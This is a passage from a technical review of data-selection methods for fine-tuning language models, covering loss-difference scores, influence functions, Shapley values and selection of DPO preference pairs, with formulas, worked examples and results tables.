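Training on 3,000 examples chosen by DavIR gave much worse results than training on the full dataset, and hardly better results than training on randomly selected examples. With 6,000 examples, or 12% of the full dataset, DavIR did better than the full dataset. The loss difference without the division never beat random selection in this table, so for this model all of the method's benefit comes from the division.

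Even the lead at 6,000 examples is uncertain. The 95% interval is 17.7 to 22.7 for DavIR and 15.9 to 20.6 for the full dataset. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially as both models answered the same questions. Zhou and colleagues report tiny p-values, but these aren't good evidence of a difference because they come from a t-test that treats the scores from 1,000 resamplings of the questions as new observations. With enough resampling, almost any difference passes such a test.

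DavIR also failed to find a smaller subset of GSM8K that worked as well as the full set. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of problems, so leaving any out reduced it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-7B lacked the mathematical ability, or that the loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to reason. DavIR did help with mixing data, as adding 3,200 selected Alpaca examples to GSM8K raised the win rate on general questions from under 10% to over 60% and reduced mathematics accuracy by about 2%.

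### The link to DPO's implicit reward

DavIR's numerator, the fall in loss after fine-tuning, equals a response's gain in log-probability in DPO. DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times that gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that choosing examples by the numerator alone selects those with the highest implicit reward.

The algebra is right, but the word "reward" is misleading here. The fine-tuned model was trained to imitate a dataset, without any preference data, so its implicit reward measures how much more probable this training has made a response. A refusal pasted into the dataset by accident would have a high reward if the model had learned to reproduce it.

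Zhou and colleagues also modified DPO itself, dividing each response's gain by the absolute value of its log-probability under the reference policy. On UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs, this reduced the correlation between the DPO objective and the difference in response length from 0.38 to 0.07. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored a relative 8% higher on AlpacaEval than one trained with ordinary DPO.

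### Scoring tokens instead of responses

Comparing tokens within a response avoids having to compare long responses with short ones. Kaddour and colleagues selected whole sequences of text when they found no benefit from RHO-LOSS in pretraining. A later method, Rho-1, computes the loss difference for each token and trains only on the highest-scoring tokens. Its comparison model has had extra training on a high-quality dataset. In *ssToken*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as finding tokens whose loss starts high and falls during training, and skipping those whose loss stays low, stays high or rises.

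Qin and colleagues replaced the comparison model with an earlier copy of the model in training, such as the base model. A token scores highly if the current model predicts it much better than the earlier copy did. At the start of training the two models are identical, so selection is nearly random.

They also argue that loss alone misses some important tokens, because a token can stay hard to predict and still determine the rest of the answer. Their method therefore adds a second score, which measures how much attention weight the model places on the prompt when processing each response token. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, combining the two scores beat training on every token by up to 4.3% and earlier token-selection methods by up to 2.8%.

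### When the comparison model has seen the answers

RHO-LOSS can recognise a mislabelled example because the holdout model has never trained on it. DavIR gives up this protection, since its comparison model has trained on every example it scores. Write $L_{-i}$ for the loss on example $i$ of a model fine-tuned on everything except that example. The undivided score is then

$$L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{full}} = (L_{\text{base}} - L_{-i}) + (L_{-i} - L_{\text{full}})$$

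The left bracket measures what the model learns about this example from the others, which is close to what RHO-LOSS is designed to measure. The right bracket measures what the model learns only by training on the example itself. For a typical example, training on the other data already removes most of the loss, so there is little left to memorise. For a mislabelled example, memorisation may account for nearly the whole score.

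In the earlier RHO-LOSS table, the router question with a refusal pasted in by mistake scored only 0.1. If a fully fine-tuned model memorised the refusal and its loss on that response fell from 3.0 to 0.6, the DavIR score would be 0.80. The faulty example would then rank above the best one in the table, the frozen program question, which would score 0.78 with a fall from 1.8 to 0.4.

How often this happens depends on how many times the model passes over the data, how fast it learns and how large it is. After one quick pass, it may have memorised little. A score that uses a comparison model trained on a separate holdout set excludes noisy, unlearnable points. If the comparison model is trained on the full dataset, the score excludes them only if the model hasn't memorised the noise, so *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) goes too far in describing such a score as excluding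 them.

Errors that recur throughout a dataset, such as refusals of harmless questions containing the word "kill", would score highly even if the model did not memorise them. Zhou and colleagues write that DavIR captures whether data are learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt, but it uses no holdout set and so has no independent measure of what is worth learning. They warn that the method assumes nothing about the safety of the original data and call for separate safety checks.

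*DavIR* does not test whether its score detects deliberately planted errors. The closest test is in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, which corrupted the worked solutions of 40% of GSM8K's training problems by dropping steps, shuffling them or having a weaker model rewrite them. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data reduced an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy from 75.3% to 52.8%. When the examples were weighted by RHO-LOSS, using a separate holdout set of 1,000 clean problems, accuracy was 79.5%, close to the 81.9% reached with uncorrupted data. The experiment did not include a comparison model trained on the corrupted problems, so the risk in DavIR remains untested.

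A developer could remove the memorisation without collecting more data by splitting the training set in two, as Mindermann and colleagues did. Two runs, each on half the data, take about as much computation as one run on all of it. Recurring errors would still score highly, because they appear in both halves. Qin and colleagues' approach gives some of the same protection without extra computation, because on the first pass the current model scores each response before training on it.

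### Replacing the holdout model with a prompt

The in-context approximation keeps the holdout set but trains no holdout model. It starts from the exact score in the 2022 derivation, in which the second loss comes from a model trained on both $D_t$ and the holdout set $H$. The new method uses the current model for both losses and puts holdout examples in its prompt for the second:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = L(y \mid x; D_t) - L(y \mid C, x; D_t)$$

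Here $C$ contains the three holdout examples most similar to the candidate, as measured by a separate model that represents texts as vectors. For the question about a frozen program, $C$ might contain answered questions about a crashed browser, a stuck printer queue and an unresponsive phone. If these examples make the candidate's response much easier to predict, the candidate gets a high score.

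The justification is earlier evidence that putting examples in a prompt changes a model's behaviour in much the same way as a training step on them. According to the conference abstract, the two are equivalent under a local linear approximation. How close they are for a given model and dataset has to be measured.

The paper's formula for the holdout loss appears to contain a misprint. Reversing the signs in the 2022 result gives

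$$L(H; D_t, (x,y)) = L(y \mid x; D_t, H) - L(y \mid x; D_t) + L(H; D_t)$$

where $L(H; \cdot)$ is the loss on the holdout set. The paper has a minus sign before the last term. In the earlier example of a learner choosing between two rules, the correct formula gives 0.25 − 0.51 + 0.69 = 0.43, which matches the loss for the holdout probability of 0.65. With a minus sign the result would be −0.95, and a negative log-probability cannot be below zero. The mistake doesn't affect the method, because the last term is the same for every candidate and drops out of the ranking.

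#### Weighting examples instead of discarding them

Where RHO-LOSS skips all but the top tenth of each batch, the in-context method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its gradient by that weight:

$$w_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_i$ is the example's score and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the batch. If the four examples in the earlier RHO-LOSS table formed a batch, their scores of 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.4 would become weights of 0, 0.07, 0.21 and 1. The beekeeper's question would keep a fifth of its influence, where a strict cut-off would remove it, though the mislabelled question would keep a little too. The weights are also relative, so the best example in a bad batch still gets full weight.

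In a test with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, weighting did better than any of three cut-offs. A judge preferred the model trained on the top quarter of examples to the weighted model 48.7% of the time. That figure fell to about 40% for models trained on the top half or the top tenth. A cut-off can therefore work nearly as well as weighting if the developer chooses the right one.

#### Win rates

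The main experiments cover supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO, each on two datasets with each of four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference policy. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons that the in-context method won, with the range over the eight settings in brackets. One-shot learning, the third method, scores an example by how much putting it in the prompt lowers the loss on the holdout set.

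| Training method | Against ordinary training | Against RHO-LOSS | Against one-shot learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80 (71–85) | 51 (47–54) | 61 (57–67) |
| DPO | 70 (61–80) | 50 (47–57) | 57 (54–60) |
| SimPO | 70 (62–94) | 48 (46–51) | 54 (50–58) |

The method clearly beats ordinary training and roughly ties with RHO-LOSS, losing narrowly in 16 of the 24 settings, but it is faster than RHO-LOSS. On one model and dataset, it added about 1.5% to training time, compared with 10% for RHO-LOSS. Nearly all the difference came from the 90 minutes spent training RHO-LOSS's holdout model. The holdout model was as large as the model being trained, so using a smaller one for several runs would narrow the gap.

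The judge, GPT-4o, was told to pick the response closer to the dataset's answer in content, length and style, "not necessarily the higher quality". One holdout set consisted of sports questions from Yahoo Answers, where many replies are only a few words long. When asked whether any sport favours small people, the original LLaMA model listed gymnastics, wrestling and several others, with reasons. The dataset's answer was "A Jockey", and the model trained with the new method replied "Polo". A win therefore means that the model's responses have become more like those in the holdout set, which is an improvement only if the holdout set is good.

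The sports experiment also overstates the benefit of scoring, because the holdout examples were part of the training data. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained only on the holdout examples reached a perplexity of 12.4 (lower is better), compared with 16.7 for ordinary training on all the data and 11.2 for the in-context method. Training on the holdout examples alone therefore achieved most of the gain. When these examples were excluded from training, the in-context method still won 89% of comparisons with ordinary training, but its perplexity was 14.1, compared with 12.1 for RHO-LOSS.

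Most results come from a single training run. In one such run, the method beat RHO-LOSS in 54.0% of comparisons, but the average over three runs with different random seeds was 49.9%. Small differences from RHO-LOSS in the table are therefore unreliable. Over the three runs, the method still beat ordinary training in 83% of comparisons.

#### Changing weights and the choice of holdout set

An example's usefulness changes as the model learns. When the researchers recomputed the weights at five points in training, the later weights had correlations of 0.89, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.71 with the first set. The main experiments used weights computed only once, before training, so they did not use the method's ability to adapt. A model trained with weights updated five times won 52.8% of comparisons against one trained with weights computed once, a small gain at most. Methods that train a model on responses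 it has just written would need new scores continually, which could remove the savings.

The score is also not divided by response length, so the length bias that Zhou and colleagues found may affect it. The paper's examples give some reason to check which responses score highly. For an instruction to describe types of facial recognition, a clear list of four types scored 5.6, while a vague paragraph that strays into fingerprints and iris scans scored 15.4.

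None of the holdout sets in these experiments consisted of safety examples, for which choosing demonstrations by similarity could cause problems. A question about killing a computer process may have requests about killing people among its nearest neighbours. If the three holdout examples in the prompt are all refusals, they could make a mistaken refusal of the harmless question easier to predict and raise its score. Including properly answered look-alike questions in the holdout set would reduce this risk if the similarity search finds them.

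## Influence functions and Shapley values

An influence function uses a model's gradients to estimate how training on one example changes the loss on another. It requires only one model, unlike a loss-difference score.

### The influence formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics to neural networks. Let $z$ be a training example and $z'$ a target example, such as one from the holdout set. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples raises the loss on $z'$ by about

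$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A positive result means that $z$ helps, as with the leave-one-out value. Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of increasing $z$'s weight.

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the loss on the example $z$ changes with each parameter. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient, so the gradient determines the direction and strength of the example's effect. A stock refusal that the model already predicts has a gradient near zero and almost no influence. The gradient $\nabla L(z')$ measures how the loss on the target $z'$ changes with the same parameters.

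The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how steeply that loss rises when the parameters move away from their best values. Its inverse shrinks the effect of $z$ in directions where the loss rises steeply, because moving the parameters that way would raise the loss on the other examples, and magnifies the effect in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

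For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming $H$ explicitly by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z')$ once for each target, then taking its dot product with each training gradient. A common shortcut replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product $\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z)$.

An invented model with two parameters shows what the shortcut loses. The first parameter controls how readily the model refuses prompts with alarming words, and thousands of refusals in the training data constrain it. The second controls how well the model explains computer problems, and few examples constrain it. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 8 and 0.5, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.125 and 2. The target is a question about killing a process on a server, with gradient (2, 1). The table leaves out the factor $1/n$.

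| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a crashed browser, answered well | (0.5, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.125 + 2 = 2.125 |
| A question about shooting a film, answered well | (3, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.75 − 2 = −1.25 |
| A familiar refusal | (−0.02, 0) | −0.04 | −0.005 |

The dot product ranks the film question first, and a single training step on it would lower the target's loss the most. But if training continues to the minimum, the many refusals move the first parameter most of the way back, leaving mainly the film question's unwanted effect on the second parameter.

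Koh and Liang saw the same problem in a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, when many of them actually hurt.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Large neural networks rarely meet these conditions. For a simple digit classifier that does meet them, the estimates closely matched the changes Koh and Liang measured by removing each of 500 images in turn and retraining.

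### TracIn and LESS

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the assumption of a minimum by following the training run itself. A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so the loss on $z'$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z)$. Their score, TracIn, adds up these falls over every step that uses $z$. The practical version uses only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, with parameters $\theta_i$:

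$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta_i)$$

The dot product is therefore a good estimate of the immediate effect of a training step. On handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. Gradients shrink late in training, so one checkpoint from the middle of the run agreed better with the full calculation than the last one did.

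Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task. They started with about 270,000 demonstrations and a few examples of the target task, such as answering questions in several languages. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the demonstrations, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. This warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, so the gradients have far fewer entries.
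2. At each checkpoint, calculate a gradient for every demonstration. Compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
3. Compare these with the gradients of the target examples, and keep the 5% of demonstrations that match best.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the selected demonstrations.

Developers normally train language models with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Xia and colleagues therefore replace each demonstration's gradient with the step that Adam would take. They also correct a length bias like the one in loss differences. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to be smaller for long responses, so the dot product favours short ones. They instead use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores the vectors' size. As a result,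 a small gradient no longer lowers the score by itself, even though it can be a sign that the model has already learned the example.

Across three models and three tests, training on the 5% of examples that LESS selected scored higher than training on a random 5% in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It scored higher than training on the full dataset in five of them. For one target question in Bengali, simpler methods picked unrelated tasks in Bengali, while LESS picked an English question that required the same kind of reading.

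Gradient-based selection needed the warm-up to clearly outperform random selection. With Llama-2-7B, the average score was 46.0 for random selection and 46.2 for selection with gradients from the original model, though this version also lacked the Adam correction. The score rose to 47.8 with one warm-up checkpoint and 49.3 with four. Calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, but selecting data for a new target then takes less than a minute.

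### Estimates without a backward pass

Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, avoid most of this cost by considering only the model's last layer, which turns an internal vector $h$ into a probability for every possible next token. The forward pass already produces everything needed to work out this layer's gradients. The score for a training response is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\,(e'_j\cdot e_k)\,(h'_j\cdot h_k)$$

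where $j$ runs over the tokens of the target response, $k$ runs over those of the training response, and primes mark the target. The vector $h_k$ is the one from which the model predicts token $k$. The prediction error $e_k$ has an entry for each token in the vocabulary: 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, minus the model's probabilities.

Two tokens add to the score if the model represents their contexts similarly and makes similar errors on them. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently add almost nothing. In one test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 99% of the top-ranked training examples were of the same type as the target with the full formula. The share fell to 15% when the ranking compared only the internal vectors and ignored the errors.

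Deng, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the top 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model reached 48.3% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for the full training set and 42.8% for the best gradient-based method. But the targets were GSM8K's own test examples, so this result is weak evidence about accuracy on new problems.

Their medical experiment is a fairer test. They corrupted 40% of 5,000 worked answers by inserting or deleting words, and used 5,000 separate clean answers as targets. The table gives the average accuracy on five other medical tests, where the model scored 59.8% before fine-tuning. The methods DataInf and HyperINF approximate the inverse Hessian.

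| Method | Top 5% | Top 10% | Hours to score the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-Value | 60.3 | 62.4 | 0.8 |
| HyperINF | 56.3 | 60.3 | 5.3 |
| DataInf | 57.1 | 58.9 | 4.1 |
| Gradient dot product | 56.0 | 58.7 | 2.0 |

For-Value was the fastest method and the only one that improved the model with 5% of the data. But neither this comparison nor the one on GSM8K includes random selection, so it is unclear whether scoring examples works better than picking them at random. The scores also come from the model before fine-tuning, and Xia and colleagues found gradients nearly useless at that stage. The formula sums over tokens without dividing by length, so it may favour long responses.

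### Data Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Ghorbani and Zou treat the training examples as players and the model's performance as the winnings. With $V(S)$ as the score of a model trained on the set $S$, the value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

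The bracket is the improvement from adding $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. The formula averages this improvement over all such sets of each size, then averages the results over all sizes. This is the same as adding the examples in every possible order and averaging the improvement when $i$ is added.

Shapley values have several attractive properties. An example that never changes the score has a value of zero, and two examples with identical effects have equal values. If the performance measure is a sum of several measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each one. The values of all the examples sum to the improvement from training on the whole set.

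Suppose a training set contains two copies of the question about a frozen program, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the beekeeper's question, $B$. An untrained model answers 40% of harmless look-alike requests. In this exaggerated example, one or both copies of $A$ add 20 points and $B$ adds 12, so training on everything gives 72%. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Gain from $A_1$ | Gain from $A_2$ | Gain from $B$ |
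|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, B$ | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| $A_1, B, A_2$ | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| $A_2, A_1, B$ | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| $A_2, B, A_1$ | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| $B, A_1, A_2$ | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| $B, A_2, A_1$ | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **10** | **12** |

The values add up to 32, the full improvement from 40% to 72%. Leave-one-out would give each copy of $A$ a value of zero.

Thirty examples have more than a billion subsets, too many to train a model on each, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the examples instead. In each order, they add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the improvement in the model's score. Once the score is close to that of the full dataset, they stop and count the improvement from each remaining example as zero.

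In their experiments, mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest values. Examples can also have negative values without containing errors. When they valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age is the best predictor of colon cancer in the wider population, but in that centre's data, patients with and without the disease had similar ages.

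#### Values within one training run

Even with sampling, this method needs far too many training runs for a language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate game at each training step. The players are the examples in the batch, and a subset's score is how much the target's loss would fall if the step used only that subset. An example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

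For a small step, the fall in loss is roughly

$$\eta\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

In this approximation, each example adds the same amount no matter which others are in the batch, so its Shapley value is its own term in the sum, which is also its TracIn score for the step. On GPT-2, the approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss. A second-order version, which includes interactions within the batch, was within 4%.

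With enough memory, the first-order version runs as fast as ordinary training. Wang and colleagues used it on the Pile, a large pretraining text dataset, and found that about 16% of the data had negative values. Removing that data made training faster and improved the model. They also found that general text contributed most early in training, while text related to the target mattered more later.

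The method measures something narrower than the original Shapley value. Each game starts from the parameters that the full training run produced, so it ignores how leaving out an example earlier would have changed later steps. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer must also choose the target data before training begins. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original derivation applies to plain gradient descent and does not carry over directly to Adam. Xia and colleagues corrected the same problem in TracIn.

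### Why the highest-valued examples can make a poor training set

In the three-example game, a developer with room for one example would keep $B$, which has the highest value, and discard both copies of $A$. The model would then score 52%, but it would score 60% if the developer kept either copy of $A$ instead.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* proves a general version of this result. Suppose the training data fall into clusters, and each cluster adds $u$ to the score if at least one of its members is present. When examples are added in random order, a member of a cluster of size $m$ adds $u$ only if it comes before the rest of its cluster. This happens with probability $1/m$, so its Shapley value is $u/m$. If ten thousand near-identical refusals together contribute 50 points, each has a Shapley value of 0.005, and a developer who removes every example with a value below 0.01 deletes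 all of them.

If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, large clusters matter more, which cancels the Shapley value's penalty on them. Every example then has the same Shapley value, so the ranking is arbitrary. Data Banzhaf, a related method that gives every subset equal weight, penalises large clusters even more heavily, giving each member a value of $u/2^{m-1}$.

The paper's own method avoids the problem by estimating each training example's effect on each test example separately. It then chooses a whole subset at once and penalizes concentrating too much influence on any one test example, so adding another copy of something already covered gains little. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of small classifiers trained on 5% of the examples in six datasets.

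| Dataset | Random selection | Data Banzhaf | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.1 |
| IMDB | 67.5 | 67.8 | 78.2 |
| BBC | 84.9 | 80.1 | 93.3 |
| Adult | 65.5 | 59.1 | 70.2 |
| Nomao | 78.9 | 66.4 | 83.3 |
| Pol | 66.8 | 55.7 | 75.2 |

Data Banzhaf did worse than random selection on four of the six. More accurate values don't necessarily help. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, selecting data by values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random selection once more than half the data had been removed, while using values from 1,000 models still did slightly better than random.

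These datasets had only 1,000 training examples each, and the results may not carry over to language models. But the underlying problem is not limited to small datasets. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows that Data Shapley can do no better than random selection unless the performance measure meets certain conditions. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that Data Shapley works well when the dataset contains a lot of bad data, but abandons the practice of simply taking the highest-valued examples. Shapley values are therefore more useful for finding examples to inspect or remove than for choosing a small training set.

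Other scores have similar problems. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) ranked images by how often a network forgot them during training, or by the size of its error early on. With nearly all the data removed, both rankings did worse than random selection, and reversing them improved the results. Examples that are redundant in a large dataset can be essential in a small one.

Influence scores make the opposite mistake and give duplicates too much credit. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ have the same gradient at a checkpoint, LESS gives both full credit, as though training on two copies would help twice as much. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) found in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that adding interactions between examples gave better estimates for groups, at least in linear models. But no score for individual examples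 can solve the problem alone, because identical copies get identical scores and the right decision is to keep one and drop the other.

### Shapley values for preference data

The number of subsets is manageable if the players are whole datasets. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) divides the UltraFeedback preference pairs into nine sources by where their prompts came from. Training a model on every combination of sources would take 511 runs, but the paper's method takes nine, one for each source.

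They consider training on one source after another, with the model from each stage becoming the reference policy for the next. If every stage reached its exact optimum, each source would change the relative log-probabilities of two responses by a fixed amount, whatever the order. The score of response $y$ after training on a set of sources $S$ is then

$$\log\pi_0(y\mid x) + \sum_{i\in S}\big[\log\pi_i(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

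where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ is the model trained only on source $i$. The bracket is the same gain in log-probability that appears in the DPO loss. Suppose the instructions for closing a frozen program start at −40, one source raises them to −35 and another to −37. The estimate for both sources is −40 + 5 + 3 = −32. The formula leaves out a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to that prompt.

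Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues compared these estimates with models they had trained on three, six or nine sources in sequence. They used four model families and trained mainly with IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The errors were at most twice the typical difference between two runs with different random seeds.

To value the sources, they used the formula to choose a response to each prompt from a fixed list, and three reward models scored the chosen responses. With Qwen2.5 as the starting model, ShareGPT and UltraChat conversations stood out under one reward model, while most sources derived from the FLAN collection had values near zero.

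These values describe sequential training, but developers usually mix their sources. In the exact theory, for example, training on two copies of a source in sequence changes the model twice as much as training on one, while mixing the two copies has the same effect as using one. The method also values whole sources, so it cannot identify a mislabelled pair within a source.

### Two estimates of the same change

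RHO-LOSS and influence scores both estimate how much training on a candidate $z$ would lower the loss on the holdout set $H_0$ (written here with a subscript to distinguish it from the Hessian). After one small step on $z$, the holdout loss falls by about

$$\eta\,\nabla L(H_0)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

If the model takes the step on the holdout set instead, the candidate's loss falls by the same amount, because the order of the vectors in a dot product doesn't matter. RHO-LOSS approximates this fall in the candidate's loss. In the two-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.01, a step on either the browser question or the target lowers the other's loss by 0.02. The two effects remain equal when the inverse Hessian is included.

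The agreement does not hold for larger changes. A holdout model trains for many steps, often from scratch, so its losses reflect learning that gradients at the current parameters may not capture. It can also lack knowledge that the current model already has. Influence scores describe only small changes to one model, but they can show which target examples a candidate helps and which it harms. RHO-LOSS gives each candidate one score for the whole holdout set and needs a new holdout model for each new target.

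DavIR instead scores a candidate by how much its loss falls over training. Garima and colleagues showed that if each step trains on one example, the total fall is the sum of every training example's influence on the candidate. That sum includes the candidate's influence on itself, which therefore raises its DavIR score. Self-influence corresponds roughly to memorisation, so it tends to be large for mislabelled examples. When Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's labels to plausible wrong ones and ranked the images by self-influence, they found more than 80% of the errors in the top fifth.

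## Easy, medium or hard preference pairs

Three studies from 2025 used quantities from DPO to decide which preference pairs to keep. One recommends the easiest pairs, another the hardest, and the third those in the middle. All three report that a model trained on the selected pairs can match or beat one trained on the full dataset.

### Keeping the easiest half

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder to learn than others. They used DPO to train four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each on different samples of UltraFeedback, and tracked 300 pairs outside the training data. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the implicit reward margin stayed above 0.4. At their usual β of 0.01, a margin of 0.4 means that the preferred response has gained 40 more in log-probability than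 the rejected one. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs.

Finding this step requires testing the model after every update, so they used held-out loss as a substitute that takes less compute. They split the dataset into random halves, trained a DPO model on each half, and computed each pair's DPO loss under the model not trained on it. They did this for three splits and averaged the results. For each of the four models, held-out loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the step at which the model learned the pair.

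Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the pairs with the lowest held-out loss and trains on them from easiest to hardest. The selection matters more than the order, since shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 after training on all of UltraFeedback or on its easiest half. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

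| Model and measure | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, win rate | 15.5 | 25.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 18.2 | 24.9 | 6.7 |

These are large gains. The best of the modified DPO algorithms compared reached length-controlled win rates of 24.4 and 23.1 when trained on all the pairs. However, Gao and colleagues chose to keep half the data after seeing results from a different judge on the same 805 AlpacaEval questions, so their figures may be slightly too high.

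But Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was lower after Selective DPO (14.5%) than after ordinary DPO (30.4%). Gao and colleagues attribute this to the method excluding many mathematics pairs as too hard, and to the model often giving a correct answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

They ran further tests with Mistral on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs to find out why hard pairs do harm. Performance still dropped when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, mixed random pairs into every batch in case the model was forgetting the easy ones, or changed the learning rate.

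They concluded that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, and tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. They trained each model on the pairs from easiest to hardest and fitted a parabola to the win rates to estimate where performance peaked. The peak came after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. With ten runs per size, the trend is fairly convincing for this model family and dataset. The trend doesn't establish the cause, because larger models might also cope better with bad labels.

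### Keeping the smallest reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They score each pair by its implicit reward margin, which they call the reward gap, under a model that has already been through preference training. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

Their argument starts from the size of the DPO gradient for a pair with margin $m$:

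$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\| = \sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla m\|$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight that Rafailov and colleagues identified. It shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs with a small positive gap give a stronger training signal than pairs with a large one. The label also provides the most information when the gap is zero, because the model then considers either response equally likely to be preferred.

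The argument doesn't cover negative gaps. The factor is even larger at a margin of −3, but there the model ranks the pair against the label as confidently as it ranks a pair correctly at +3. Qi and colleagues regard negative gaps as undesirable and assume that good data has none, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, which puts the most negative ones first. The argument also leaves out $\|\nabla m\|$, which differs between pairs. In addition, a pair that is hard for the scoring model may be easy for the model in training.

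They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on four datasets. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three contain synthetic ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Number of pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
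| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data every time, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On Skywork, the random tenth also beat the full dataset, so more than half of the improvement over full training came from using less data. The practical benefit is speed. On Skywork, scoring the pairs and training on a tenth of them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for full training.

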